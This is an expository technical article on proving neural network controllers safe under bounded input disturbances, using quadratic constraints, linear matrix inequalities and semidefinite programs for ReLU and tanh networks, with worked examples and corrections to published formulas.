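# Proving neural network controllers safe under bounded input disturbances with linear matrix inequalities

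## The problem: a controller, a bounded disturbance and a safe region

A neural network controller is a trained function that turns measurements of a physical system into control actions. Engineers train some of these controllers by reinforcement learning and others to imitate an older, slower control scheme. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) includes an example of the second kind, a network that imitates a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every time step. The network needs less computation, but the original controller's guarantees do not carry over to it. Verifying the network means proving that its actions stay within stated limits for every measurement it may receive, including wrong ones. Linear matrix inequalities, a standard tool of control theory, provide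 one way to find and check such a proof.

Suppose a neural network controls a cart that balances a pole. A sensor measures the pole's angle, and the network computes the horizontal force that the motor should apply. The sensor can err by up to 0.07 degrees in either direction, and the motor must never receive a command above 10 newtons. When the pole is at 1 degree, the network may receive any angle from 0.93 to 1.07 degrees. The largest force it commands over that whole interval must be within the limit, so evaluating the network only at 1 degree can't prove it safe.

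### The network and the claim

The controllers in question are feedforward networks: data pass through a fixed sequence of layers and never loop back inside the network. With $\ell$ hidden layers, the computation is

$$x^0 = x, \qquad x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k) \ \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, \ell-1, \qquad f(x) = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell .$$

Here $x$ is the measurement and $u = f(x)$ the control action. The superscripts number the layers and are not powers. The matrices $W^k$ and vectors $b^k$ hold the weights and biases, which are fixed after training. The entries of $W^k x^k + b^k$ are the pre-activations, and the activation function $\phi$ acts on each separately. The two activation functions that matter most here are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, and $\tanh(z)$, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The network of Fazlyab and colleagues that imitates a predictive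 controller has two inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, and one output.

The function $f$ is fully known, and anyone with the weights can compute $f(x)$ for any single $x$ in microseconds. The claim is hard to prove because it covers infinitely many $x$ at once.

The disturbance set $\mathcal{X}$ contains every input that the network may receive. For a nominal measurement $x^*$ with a known error bound $\epsilon$ on each entry, it is a box:

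$$\mathcal{X} = \{x : |x_i - x_i^*| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every } i\}.$$

The output set $f(\mathcal{X})$ contains every action that the network can return on $\mathcal{X}$. The safe region $\mathcal{S}$ contains the actions that the specification allows, often a polytope, which is a region with flat faces $c_i^\top u \le d_i$. The safety claim is then

$$f(\mathcal{X}) \subseteq \mathcal{S}.$$

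For one face of the polytope, the claim is that the largest value of $c^\top f(x)$ over $\mathcal{X}$ is at most $d$. In the cart example, $c = 1$ and $d = 10$.

### Where a disturbance can enter

A controller acts on a plant, the physical system with its own state $s_t$ at time step $t$ (for the cart: position, angle and their rates of change). Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, use a linear plant model in which a bounded disturbance $w_t$ appears in two places. Without their extra terms for modelling error, and with $x_t$ for the measurement, it reads

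$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B u_t + B_w w_t, \qquad x_t = C s_t + D_w w_t, \qquad u_t = f(x_t).$$

The term $D_w w_t$ corrupts the measurement before it reaches the network. It can represent sensor noise or a deliberate attack on the sensor. The claim must hold for every point of $\mathcal{X}$, so the proof needs no assumption about how the point is chosen. The term $B_w w_t$ acts directly on the plant's state, as a gust of wind would. Choosing $B_w = B$ gives a disturbance on the control signal, since $B u_t + B w_t = B(u_t + w_t)$, and the motor then receives $u_t + w_t$ instead of the network's command $u_t$.

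Measurement error is the basic case because it is the only one of these disturbances that passes through the network within the same time step. An error on the control signal only shifts the limit on the network's output. If the amplifier can add half a newton, we need to prove that the network never commands more than 9.5 newtons instead of 10. A push on the state does not affect the current action but changes later measurements, so analyzing it requires including the feedback loop. For errors on the control signal and pushes on the state, we still need a bound on what $f$ can return over a set of inputs.

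### Why samples do not settle it

One disturbed measurement that produces a forbidden action refutes the safety claim. A million harmless ones do not establish it, because a network can misbehave on a region too small for the samples to hit. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build such a case:

$$f(x) = \frac{h}{\delta}\Big[\max(0, x-a) - 2\max(0, x-a-\delta) + \max(0, x-a-2\delta)\Big].$$

This function is zero everywhere except between $a$ and $a + 2\delta$, where it rises to a peak of height $h$. If the input ranges from 0 to 1 and the peak is one millionth wide, a million uniformly random samples will all miss it with a probability of about 37 percent, however large $h$ is.

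Trained networks do not necessarily contain such spikes, but Wang and colleagues found a large gap between random and worst-case behaviour in a trained cart-pole controller. They let the measured angle err by up to 0.07 degree at every time step. Over one million steps of random error, the pole's angle never deviated by more than about 0.073 degree. They then designed a 2,500-step error sequence within the same bound that excited a resonance of the closed loop and drove the angle to about 0.44 degree, six times as far. Random sampling did especially poorly because the deviation built up through coordinated errors over many steps. It would do much better on a single network evaluation with one uncertain input. Even so, the random test would have supported a safety limit that the controller can break.

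A grid of samples becomes a proof if something bounds the network's output between the grid points. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, take a similar approach. They cut the input set into small boxes and bound the output over each box by linear programming. The obstacle is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten divisions per input give a hundred boxes for two inputs and ten billion for ten.

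### Why exact answers are expensive

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if it always either finds an input that violates the specification or proves that none exists (Soltanalian, 2026, *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*). Exact methods for ReLU networks are both sound and complete.

They use the fact that a ReLU neuron has only two modes, passing its pre-activation through or returning zero. Once the mode of every neuron is fixed, the network is an affine function on the corresponding part of $\mathcal{X}$, and a linear program finds its largest output there. The 48 hidden neurons of the controller described above have $2^{48}$ combinations of modes, about 280 trillion. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, and mixed-integer programming, which encodes each mode as a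 variable equal to 0 or 1, discard most combinations without checking them individually. Fazlyab and colleagues note that the running time of these methods still grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

Complexity theory suggests that a better search algorithm will not remove this worst case. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it and most researchers expect that none exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. An earlier version of that work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), traces the difficulty to the ReLU neurons and not to the input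 values. This is consistent with the earlier point that finding the input is easy given the right modes.

The problem remains hard under several natural changes. Changing the shape of the disturbance set does not help, because Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for every input set that contains an open set. Restricting the network's width does not help either, because Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved NP-completeness for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, with boxes as input and target sets. Soltanalian's technical report shows, under a standard complexity assumption, that adding a little noise to the weights does not remove the hardness in general. It constructs one-hidden-layer networks that stay hard under small random changes to every weight.

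For $\tanh$, the exact question involves equations with transcendental functions, and whether any algorithm can always decide them depends on unproven hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues therefore study a version with a numerical tolerance, which is also NP-complete, even for networks of width six.

All of these results concern worst cases, and verification is often easier for controllers than for image classifiers because controllers tend to have fewer inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives an exact algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. Its running time is polynomial in the number of neurons for a fixed number of inputs, but exponential in the number of inputs. Deeper networks follow a similar pattern. With $d$ inputs and $\ell$ hidden layers of at most $m$ neurons, the number of pieces on which the network is affine grows at most like $m^{\ell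 d}$. For two layers of 32 neurons, this is about a million with two inputs and about $10^{30}$ with ten. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that going through these pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method in general, if a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability holds. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the depth can grow.

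The theory rules out a method that stays exact and fast on every network, but exact verification of a small controller may well succeed, and complete tools keep improving. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest that compares verification tools for scalability and speed on common hardware.

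### What an over-approximation can prove

The way out is to give up completeness and keep soundness. Instead of the output set, one computes a simpler set $\tilde{\mathcal{Y}}$ that contains it. If $\tilde{\mathcal{Y}}$ lies inside the safe region, then so does everything in it:

$$f(\mathcal{X}) \subseteq \tilde{\mathcal{Y}} \subseteq \mathcal{S}.$$

The proof is valid even if the over-approximation is crude. But if $\tilde{\mathcal{Y}}$ extends outside the safe region, the part outside may or may not contain a real output.

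A network with two neurons shows both possibilities. Let

$$f(x) = \max(0, x+1) - \max(0, x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

For negative $x$ the output is $x + 1$, and from zero onwards it is 1, so the true output set is the interval from 0 to 1. Bounding each neuron separately gives a range of 0 to 2 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second, so their difference lies between −1 and 2. This interval is a valid over-approximation, and it proves that the output never exceeds 2.5. It cannot prove a limit of 1.5, which holds, or a limit of 0.8, which does not, and the over-approximation alone gives no way to tell these two cases apart.

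The interval is too wide because separate bounds allow the first neuron to be at its maximum while the second is at zero, although no single $x$ produces both values. The gap between the certified bound of 2 and the true maximum of 1 is the method's conservatism. If a proof attempt fails, one can try a tighter over-approximation, divide $\mathcal{X}$ into smaller sets, or search directly for a violating input.

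### Quadratic forms and matrix inequalities

The method at hand builds tighter over-approximations from quadratic inequalities, which can relate several neurons to one another. It handles them as matrices. A symmetric matrix $M$ and a vector $v$ give a number $v^\top M v$, called a quadratic form. In the 2×2 case,

$$\begin{bmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} p & q \\ q & r \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} v_1 \\ v_2 \end{bmatrix} = p v_1^2 + 2 q v_1 v_2 + r v_2^2 .$$

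The matrix is positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, if this number is nonnegative for every $v$. Equivalently, $M$ has no negative eigenvalue. A 2×2 matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when $p \ge 0$, $r \ge 0$ and $pr - q^2 \ge 0$. A matrix is negative semidefinite, written $M \preceq 0$, if $-M$ is positive semidefinite.

Now take the function $4x - x^2$ and look for the smallest number $d$ that it never exceeds. The requirement $4x - x^2 \le d$ for all $x$ is the same as $x^2 - 4x + d \ge 0$ for all $x$, or

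$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & d \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x.$$

The entry 1 in the vector lets the matrix form include the linear and constant terms. The inequality holds for all $x$ exactly when the matrix is positive semidefinite, which requires $d - 4 \ge 0$. With $d = 3$, the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, and the expression equals −1 at $x = 2$.

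This condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a symmetric matrix whose entries depend affinely on the unknowns to be positive (or negative) semidefinite. The only unknown in the example is $d$, because a single matrix condition has replaced infinitely many inequalities, one for each $x$. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. Here the SDP minimises $d$ and gives 4, the true maximum of the function.

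Larger problems remain manageable because the solutions of an LMI form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. Interior-point solvers use this property to find a solution efficiently when one exists. The bound in the example is exact because it involves a single quadratic function on the whole real line. A network on a box requires many quadratic inequalities, and the rule that merges them into one matrix, called the S-procedure, can make the bound conservative.

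### Where the method comes from

Control theorists used quadratic inequalities to describe hard-to-analyze components long before anyone applied the idea to trained networks. Megretski and Rantzer's *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1997) gave robust control, the study of systems with uncertain parts, a common framework for this. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, in *Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2018), used a semidefinite program to certify ReLU networks with several layers. Fazlyab and colleagues applied the quadratic constraints of robust control to the same task, in a paper that circulated from 2019 and appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2022. They added the constant entry 1 to the vector in each quadratic form, which lets the constraints express fixed bounds on a neuron's output, and extended the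 approach to $\tanh$ and other activation functions. They named the resulting semidefinite program DeepSDP.

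## Writing the disturbance set and each neuron as quadratic inequalities

DeepSDP works only with quadratic inequalities, so the disturbance set and the activation functions must both take that form. A set $\mathcal{X}$ satisfies the quadratic constraint (QC) given by a symmetric matrix $P$ if

$$v^\top P v \ge 0 \ \text{ with } v = \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

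Points outside $\mathcal{X}$ may also satisfy the inequality, so a single QC usually describes a set larger than $\mathcal{X}$. If several matrices meet the condition, so does any sum of them with nonnegative weights. These weights, called multipliers, are unknowns, and the solver finds the values that give the best bound.

### Boxes

Suppose that the entry $x_i$ of the measurement lies between $\underline{x}_i$ and $\bar{x}_i$. Then

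$$(x_i - \underline{x}_i)(\bar{x}_i - x_i) \ge 0 .$$

The converse also holds, because the two factors cannot both be negative. One quadratic inequality therefore replaces the two linear ones without any loss. Multiplying it by $2\gamma_i$ with $\gamma_i \ge 0$, adding up over all entries and collecting terms gives the matrix that Fazlyab and colleagues use for a box:

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} -2\Gamma & \Gamma s \\ s^\top \Gamma & -2\sum_i \gamma_i\, \underline{x}_i \bar{x}_i \end{bmatrix}, \qquad s = \underline{x} + \bar{x}, \quad \Gamma = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_{n_x}), \quad \gamma_i \ge 0 .$$

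Each of the $n_x$ inputs has one multiplier. For the pole angle, which lies between 0.93 and 1.07 degrees, the inequality with multiplier $\gamma$ is $2\gamma(-x^2 + 2x - 0.9951) \ge 0$.

On the square where two inputs both lie between −1 and 1, the weighted sum of their constraints gives $\gamma_1(1 - x_1^2) + \gamma_2(1 - x_2^2) \ge 0$. If both multipliers are positive, this inequality describes an ellipse through the four corners of the square. Equal multipliers give a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$, and increasing $\gamma_1$ narrows the ellipse along $x_1$. The intersection of all these ellipses is exactly the square, but a single certificate uses only one of them. The solver chooses the ellipse that suits the output bound being proved.

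Points in a box satisfy many more quadratic inequalities, since the product of the slacks in any two of the box's $2n_x$ linear inequalities is also nonnegative. There are $2n_x^2 - n_x$ such products, or 190 for ten inputs, compared with the ten used above. In Fazlyab and colleagues' numerical experiments, the additional products did not tighten the bounds.

### Ellipsoids, polytopes and zonotopes

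Some disturbances have limits that a box describes badly. If the limit applies to the combined size of several errors, the natural set is an ellipsoid $\|Ex + e\|_2 \le 1$. Its defining inequality is already quadratic, so it needs a single multiplier $\mu \ge 0$:

$$\mu\big(1 - (Ex + e)^\top (Ex + e)\big) \ge 0 .$$

A polytope with $m$ faces is the set of all $x$ with $Hx \le h$. Within it, $H_i x - h_i$ is nonpositive for every row $i$, and the product of two nonpositive numbers is nonnegative:

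$$(H_i x - h_i)(H_j x - h_j) \ge 0 \quad \text{for } i \ne j .$$

A polytope with $m$ faces has $m(m-1)/2$ multipliers, one per pair of faces, which is 15 for a hexagon. A point that violates both inequalities in a pair also makes their product nonnegative. For example, the quadrant $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ yields only the product $x_1 x_2 \ge 0$, which the opposite quadrant also satisfies. Fazlyab and colleagues show that the products describe exactly the polytope if no point violates all the face inequalities at once. Every nonempty bounded polytope meets this condition.

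A zonotope is the image of a unit cube under an affine map, $x = x_c + Gw$ with all $m$ entries of $w$ between 0 and 1. Such sets arise when a few independent error sources affect several measurements together, as in the term $D_w w_t$ of the plant model. Here Fazlyab and colleagues leave the whole matrix $P$ unknown and require that

$$\begin{bmatrix} G & x_c \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top P \begin{bmatrix} G & x_c \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 2\Gamma & -\Gamma \mathbf{1} \\ -\mathbf{1}^\top \Gamma & 0 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0$$

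for some diagonal $\Gamma \ge 0$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. Multiplying from both sides by the vector $(w, 1)$ shows why this works. The quadratic form of $P$ at $x$ is then at least $2\sum_i \gamma_i w_i(1 - w_i)$, which is nonnegative on the cube. The solver has to find $m$ multipliers and the $(n_x+1)(n_x+2)/2$ independent entries of $P$. A simpler route is to treat $w$ as the network's input. The first layer then computes $W^0 G w + (W^0 x_c + b^0)$, the disturbance set is a box again, and $m$ multipliers suffice.

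### The exact description of a ReLU neuron

The same device works for an activation function if one treats its graph as the set. Let $z$ be a neuron's pre-activation and $y = \phi(z)$ its output. The function satisfies the QC given by a symmetric matrix $Q$ if

$$\begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}^\top Q \begin{bmatrix} z \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } y = \phi(z).$$

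The method then drops the function $\phi$ and keeps only the inequalities. This over-approximates the neuron, since its input-output pairs $(z, y)$ are among those that satisfy the inequalities.

For ReLU, three constraints recover the graph completely:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y(y - z) = 0 .$$

The equation means that $y$ is either 0 or $z$, and the two inequalities select the larger one, which is $\max(0, z)$. Giving the constraints the multipliers $\eta$, $\nu$ and $\lambda$ and adding them up yields

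$$2\lambda\, y(z - y) + 2\nu (y - z) + 2\eta\, y \ge 0, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \lambda & -\nu \\ \lambda & -2\lambda & \nu + \eta \\ -\nu & \nu + \eta & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The multipliers $\nu$ and $\eta$ must be nonnegative. The multiplier $\lambda$ may have either sign because $y(z-y)$, and therefore any multiple of it, is zero at every point of the graph. A positive $\lambda$ brings in the inequality $y(z-y) \ge 0$, which forces $y$ to lie between 0 and $z$. This is the only inequality in the sum that bounds $y$ from above, since the two linear constraints only bound it from below.

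*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) replaces the equation $y(y-z) = 0$ with $y(z-y) \ge 0$. This describes the same graph, because multiplying $y \ge 0$ by $y - z \ge 0$ gives the opposite inequality. But a certificate only adds weighted constraints and never multiplies them together, so keeping the equation, which allows a negative $\lambda$, gives the solver an additional option.

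The bound for the whole network can be inexact even when every neuron is described exactly. Part of the gap comes from treating neurons separately, and constraints between neurons can reduce it.

### Sectors and slopes

No finite list of quadratic constraints reproduces the graph of $\tanh$ exactly, so the curve has to sit inside a larger region. Control theorists often use a sector, the region between two lines through the origin with slopes $\alpha \le \beta$. A point $(z, y)$ lies in the sector if

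$$(y - \alpha z)(y - \beta z) \le 0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad (\alpha + \beta)\, zy - \alpha\beta\, z^2 - y^2 \ge 0 .$$

Both ReLU and $\tanh$ lie in the sector from 0 to 1. The ReLU graph runs along the edges of this sector, so two linear inequalities were enough to isolate it. The graph of $\tanh$ runs through the interior, so the sector constraint captures little of its shape and does not make $y$ level off as $z$ grows. At $z = 3$, the sector admits every $y$ from 0 to 3, although $\tanh(3)$ is 0.995. Adding $1 - y^2 \ge 0$, which holds because $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, narrows this range to $0 \le y \le 1$.

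A sector also does not limit how steep the function is. A function can oscillate rapidly between the two lines and still satisfy the constraint. The slope constraint rules this out by comparing two points of the graph, $(z, y)$ and $(z^*, y^*)$:

$$\big(y - y^* - \alpha(z - z^*)\big)\big(y - y^* - \beta(z - z^*)\big) \le 0 .$$

A slope restriction requires the chord between any two points on the activation function's graph to have a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For $\tanh$, the values 0 and 1 work, since its derivative $1 - \tanh^2(z)$ lies in that range. The constraint also applies to the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which fits in no sector through the origin because it equals one half at $z = 0$.

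If $(z^*, y^*)$ is a known point, the slope constraint is a sector with its tip moved to that point, and it needs one multiplier per neuron. For example, if $z^* = 2$, then $y^* = \tanh(2) \approx 0.964$, and at $z = 3$ the shifted sector admits $y$ from 0.964 to 1.964. Adding $1 - y^2 \ge 0$ narrows this range to 0.964 to 1. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest this kind of refinement and illustrate it by intersecting three sectors around $\tanh$. If both points are unknown and belong to different neurons, the slope constraint links those neurons.

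Sectors can also describe an entire network instead of a single neuron. In *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025) derive such sectors for networks without bias terms by passing linear bounds from layer to layer.

### Bounds on the pre-activations

The constraints so far hold for every real $z$, but a neuron in a controller only receives values that the disturbance set can produce. If a pre-activation only varies between 1 and 2 under sensor error, the constraints don't need to hold for $\tanh$ at −5, so they can be much tighter.

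Interval bound propagation finds such a range by pushing a box through the network one layer at a time. Suppose that the inputs of a layer lie in a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$. A pre-activation is $z = a^\top x + b$, with $a^\top$ a row of the weight matrix. Writing $x = c + \delta$, its largest value is $a^\top c + b$ plus the maximum of $a^\top \delta$ over all $|\delta_j| \le r_j$. The maximum takes $\delta_j = r_j$ where the weight is positive and $\delta_j = -r_j$ where it is negative. The bounds are therefore

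$$a^\top c + b \pm \sum_j |a_j|\, r_j .$$

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) gives this derivation. ReLU and $\tanh$ never decrease, so if $z$ lies between $\underline{z}$ and $\bar{z}$, then $y$ lies between $\phi(\underline{z})$ and $\phi(\bar{z})$. The resulting box bounds the input to the next layer. The procedure takes little more computation than evaluating the network.

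The bounds are valid for each neuron, but they ignore how neurons depend on one another, so they can become looser with each layer, even without activation functions. If a layer rotates the square $|x_1| \le 1$, $|x_2| \le 1$ by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result has half-width $\sqrt{2}$. If the next layer rotates it back, the true set is the original square, but interval propagation starts from the larger box and returns a half-width of 2. Ten such rotations increase the half-width 32-fold. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that this wrapping effect makes the bounds grow exponentially with depth compared to the best possible ones, even for maps that preserve all distances.

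Several methods use more computation for this step. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that starts with interval bounds and then runs CROWN, a backward pass that carries linear bounds through the network. Khalife and colleagues enclose the outputs of each hidden layer in a polytope, solving one semidefinite program per face, and then bound the next pre-activations by linear programming. On ACAS Xu, a standard set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their intervals were on average 39.3 percent narrower than those from interval propagation in the fifth hidden layer and 61.9 percent narrower in the sixth. Solver time per face rose from 0.03 seconds in the first layer to 14.2 seconds in the sixth.

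The bounds can enter the certificate directly, as the box constraints $(z - \underline{z})(\bar{z} - z) \ge 0$ and $(y - \underline{y})(\bar{y} - y) \ge 0$. They also make the description of the activation function more precise. Any constraint derived from the bounds may be false outside the interval, so the bounds must be correct.

### ReLU neurons that never switch

If the lower bound $\underline{z}$ is at least zero, a ReLU neuron is active on the whole disturbance set and computes $y = z$. If the upper bound $\bar{z}$ is at most zero, the neuron is inactive and returns $y = 0$. Only the remaining neurons, called unstable, need a nonlinear description, and tighter bounds leave fewer of them.

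In the two-neuron network $f(x) = \max(0, x+1) - \max(0, x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, the first neuron's pre-activation lies between 0 and 2, so the neuron is always active and $f(x) = x + 1 - y_2$, where $y_2$ is the second neuron's output. The ReLU constraint $y_2 \ge x$ then gives $f(x) \le 1$, which is the true maximum. Bounding the two neurons' outputs separately gave an upper bound of 2.

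Khalife and colleagues remove the stable neurons before building the semidefinite program. For an inactive neuron they delete its row of weights, its bias and the column of the next weight matrix that its output would multiply. For an active one they substitute $y = z$. Fazlyab and colleagues keep all neurons and instead give the multipliers more freedom. For an active neuron, $y \ge z$ becomes an equation, so $\nu$ may have either sign. For an inactive one, $y \ge 0$ becomes an equation, and $\eta$ is free. They also replace the term $2\lambda\,y(z-y)$ by

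$$-2\lambda (y - \alpha_i z)(y - \beta_i z),$$

with both slopes equal to 1 for an active neuron and both equal to 0 for an inactive one. An unstable neuron keeps the slopes 0 and 1. For an active neuron the term is $-2\lambda(y-z)^2$. With a large positive $\lambda$ it is strongly negative wherever $y$ differs from $z$, so pairs off the line $y = z$ barely affect the certificate.

The preprint of Fazlyab and colleagues contains an error at this point, which matters to anyone who implements the formula. In Lemma 4, which lists the matrix blocks for this refined description, the block that multiplies $y$ on both sides reads $Q_{22} = -2T$. The matrix $T$ holds the multipliers that link different neurons. Expanding the product above also produces $-2\lambda y^2$, so the correct block is

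$$Q_{22} = -2\big(\mathrm{diag}(\lambda) + T\big).$$

For a single unstable neuron with $T = 0$ and $\nu = \eta = 0$, the printed matrix gives the inequality $2\lambda z y \ge 0$. The lemma does not restrict the sign of $\lambda$, and with $\lambda = -1$ the inequality fails at $z = y = 1$, which is a point on the ReLU graph. With a positive $\lambda$ the inequality holds, but it only prevents $z$ and $y$ from having opposite signs and puts no upper limit on $y$.

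The missing term appears in Lemma 3 of the same preprint, the version for all real inputs, and in *Reach-SDP*, the later extension to feedback loops by Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020). They define $T$ to include $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)$, which makes $-2T$ correct there. Mixing up the two definitions would explain the slip, which does not affect the method.

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) omits the refined local constraints, on the grounds that they require more assumptions about the input set and the activation function. It uses only the exact description that holds for all real inputs.

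### Narrower sectors for tanh

For $\tanh$, pre-activation bounds narrow the sector. The ratio $\tanh(z)/z$ is close to 1 near the origin and falls as $z$ moves away from it, so on an interval from $-\bar{z}$ to $\bar{z}$ the ratio is smallest at the ends. Yin and colleagues therefore use the slopes $\alpha = \tanh(\bar{z})/\bar{z}$ and $\beta = 1$. If $\bar{z} = 1$, then $\alpha$ is 0.762. At $z = 0.5$, where the true value of $y$ is 0.462, this sector admits $y$ from 0.381 to 0.5, while the sector for all real inputs admits $y$ from 0 to 0.5. Yin and colleagues also construct narrowed sectors around other points of the curve, because a controller at equilibrium usually has nonzero pre-activations.

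An interval that excludes zero allows both slopes to be tightened. For this case the preprint of Fazlyab and colleagues gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\tanh(\bar{z})}{\bar{z}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\tanh(\underline{z})}{\underline{z}} .$$

On the interval from 1 to 2, the formula correctly gives $\alpha = 0.482$ and $\beta = 0.762$. On the interval from −2 to −1, it swaps them, giving $\alpha = 0.762$ and $\beta = 0.482$, because the end farther from zero always has the smaller ratio, and on a negative interval that is the lower end. Taking the minimum of the two ratios as $\alpha$ and the maximum as $\beta$ makes the formula correct on both positive and negative intervals. If one end is zero, its ratio is undefined and should be replaced by its limit, 1.

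This slip does not affect the semidefinite program, because swapping $\alpha$ and $\beta$ leaves the product $(y - \alpha z)(y - \beta z)$ unchanged. It would break code that tests $\alpha \le y/z \le \beta$ directly, because no value satisfies that condition when $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. The formula is also right for both signs if one reads the ratios as slopes of a lower and an upper line. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) reads them this way. It bounds $\tanh(z)$ from below by the line through the origin and the upper end of the curve, and from above by the line through the origin and the lower end. This also works for negative $z$, where the steeper line is the lower one.

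Even the tightened sector fits poorly on an interval away from zero, because both its lines must pass through the origin. On the interval from 1 to 2, it allows $y$ from 0.723 to 1.142 at the midpoint, where $\tanh$ is 0.905. The output bounds $\tanh(1)$ and $\tanh(2)$ reduce this range to 0.762 to 0.964. Lines that follow the curve fit more tightly. Between 1 and 2, $\tanh$ bends downwards, so it lies above the chord between its endpoints and below any of its tangents. At the midpoint, the chord and the tangent drawn there limit $y$ to between 0.863 and 0.905, about a tenth of the sector's width. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses chords and midpoint tangents of this kind. The quadratic constraint $(y - L(z))(U(z) - y) \ge 0$ keeps $y$ between the lower line $L(z)$ and the upper line $U(z)$. An interval that crosses zero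 requires other tangent points because $\tanh$ bends upwards below zero.

### Fitting quadratic constraints to tanh and proving them

The boundary of a sector is two straight lines, but a general quadratic inequality in $z$ and $y$ can have a curved boundary, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola. Some of these curves follow $\tanh$ much more closely than straight lines do. Khalife and colleagues search for such inequalities numerically and then prove that they are valid.

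A candidate has six unknown coefficients:

$$q(z, y) = c_1 z^2 + c_2 y^2 + c_3 zy + c_4 z + c_5 y + c_6 .$$

It should be nonnegative on the whole graph and negative at nearby points off the graph, so that its boundary runs close to the curve. The search uses sample points $(z_j, y_j)$ of both kinds and solves a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints:

$$\min_{c,\,\xi,\,\eta}\ \frac{\rho}{2}\|c\|^2 + \sum_j \kappa_j \xi_j + \sum_j \kappa'_j \eta_j$$

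$$\text{with} \quad q(z_j, y_j) \ge m - \xi_j \ \text{on the graph}, \qquad q(z_j, y_j) \le -m + \eta_j \ \text{off the graph}, \qquad \xi_j, \eta_j \ge 0 .$$

Here $m > 0$ is a safety margin, $\rho$ and the $\kappa$'s are weights that the user sets, and the slack variables $\xi_j$ and $\eta_j$ permit violations with a penalty. A soft-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, has the same structure. Some graph samples come from the part of the curve where the candidate should be tight, and others from the whole domain to keep the candidate valid elsewhere.

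The fit does not prove that $q$ is nonnegative, because $q$ could still be negative between the samples. The proof uses a sum-of-squares certificate. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative anywhere. For example, $x^2 - 4x + 4$ is never negative because it equals $(x-2)^2$. To find such a decomposition, one writes the polynomial as $v^\top G v$, where $v$ lists powers of the variables, and solves a semidefinite program for a positive semidefinite matrix $G$ that reproduces the coefficients.

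A candidate only needs to be nonnegative on the graph, not on the whole plane. The certificate can use this by including the inequalities that define the region. Take the claim that $x + 1 \ge 0$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, an interval that $1 - x^2 \ge 0$ describes. The identity

$$x + 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x^2)$$

proves it, since both terms on the right are nonnegative on the interval. In general, if the inequalities $g_j \ge 0$ define the region, the solver looks for sums of squares $\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \dots$ with

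$$q = \sigma_0 + \sum_j \sigma_j g_j .$$

If the search finds suitable $\sigma_j$, then $q$ is nonnegative on the region. A failed search does not show that $q$ is invalid, because some nonnegative polynomials have no such representation with $\sigma_j$ of the chosen degree.

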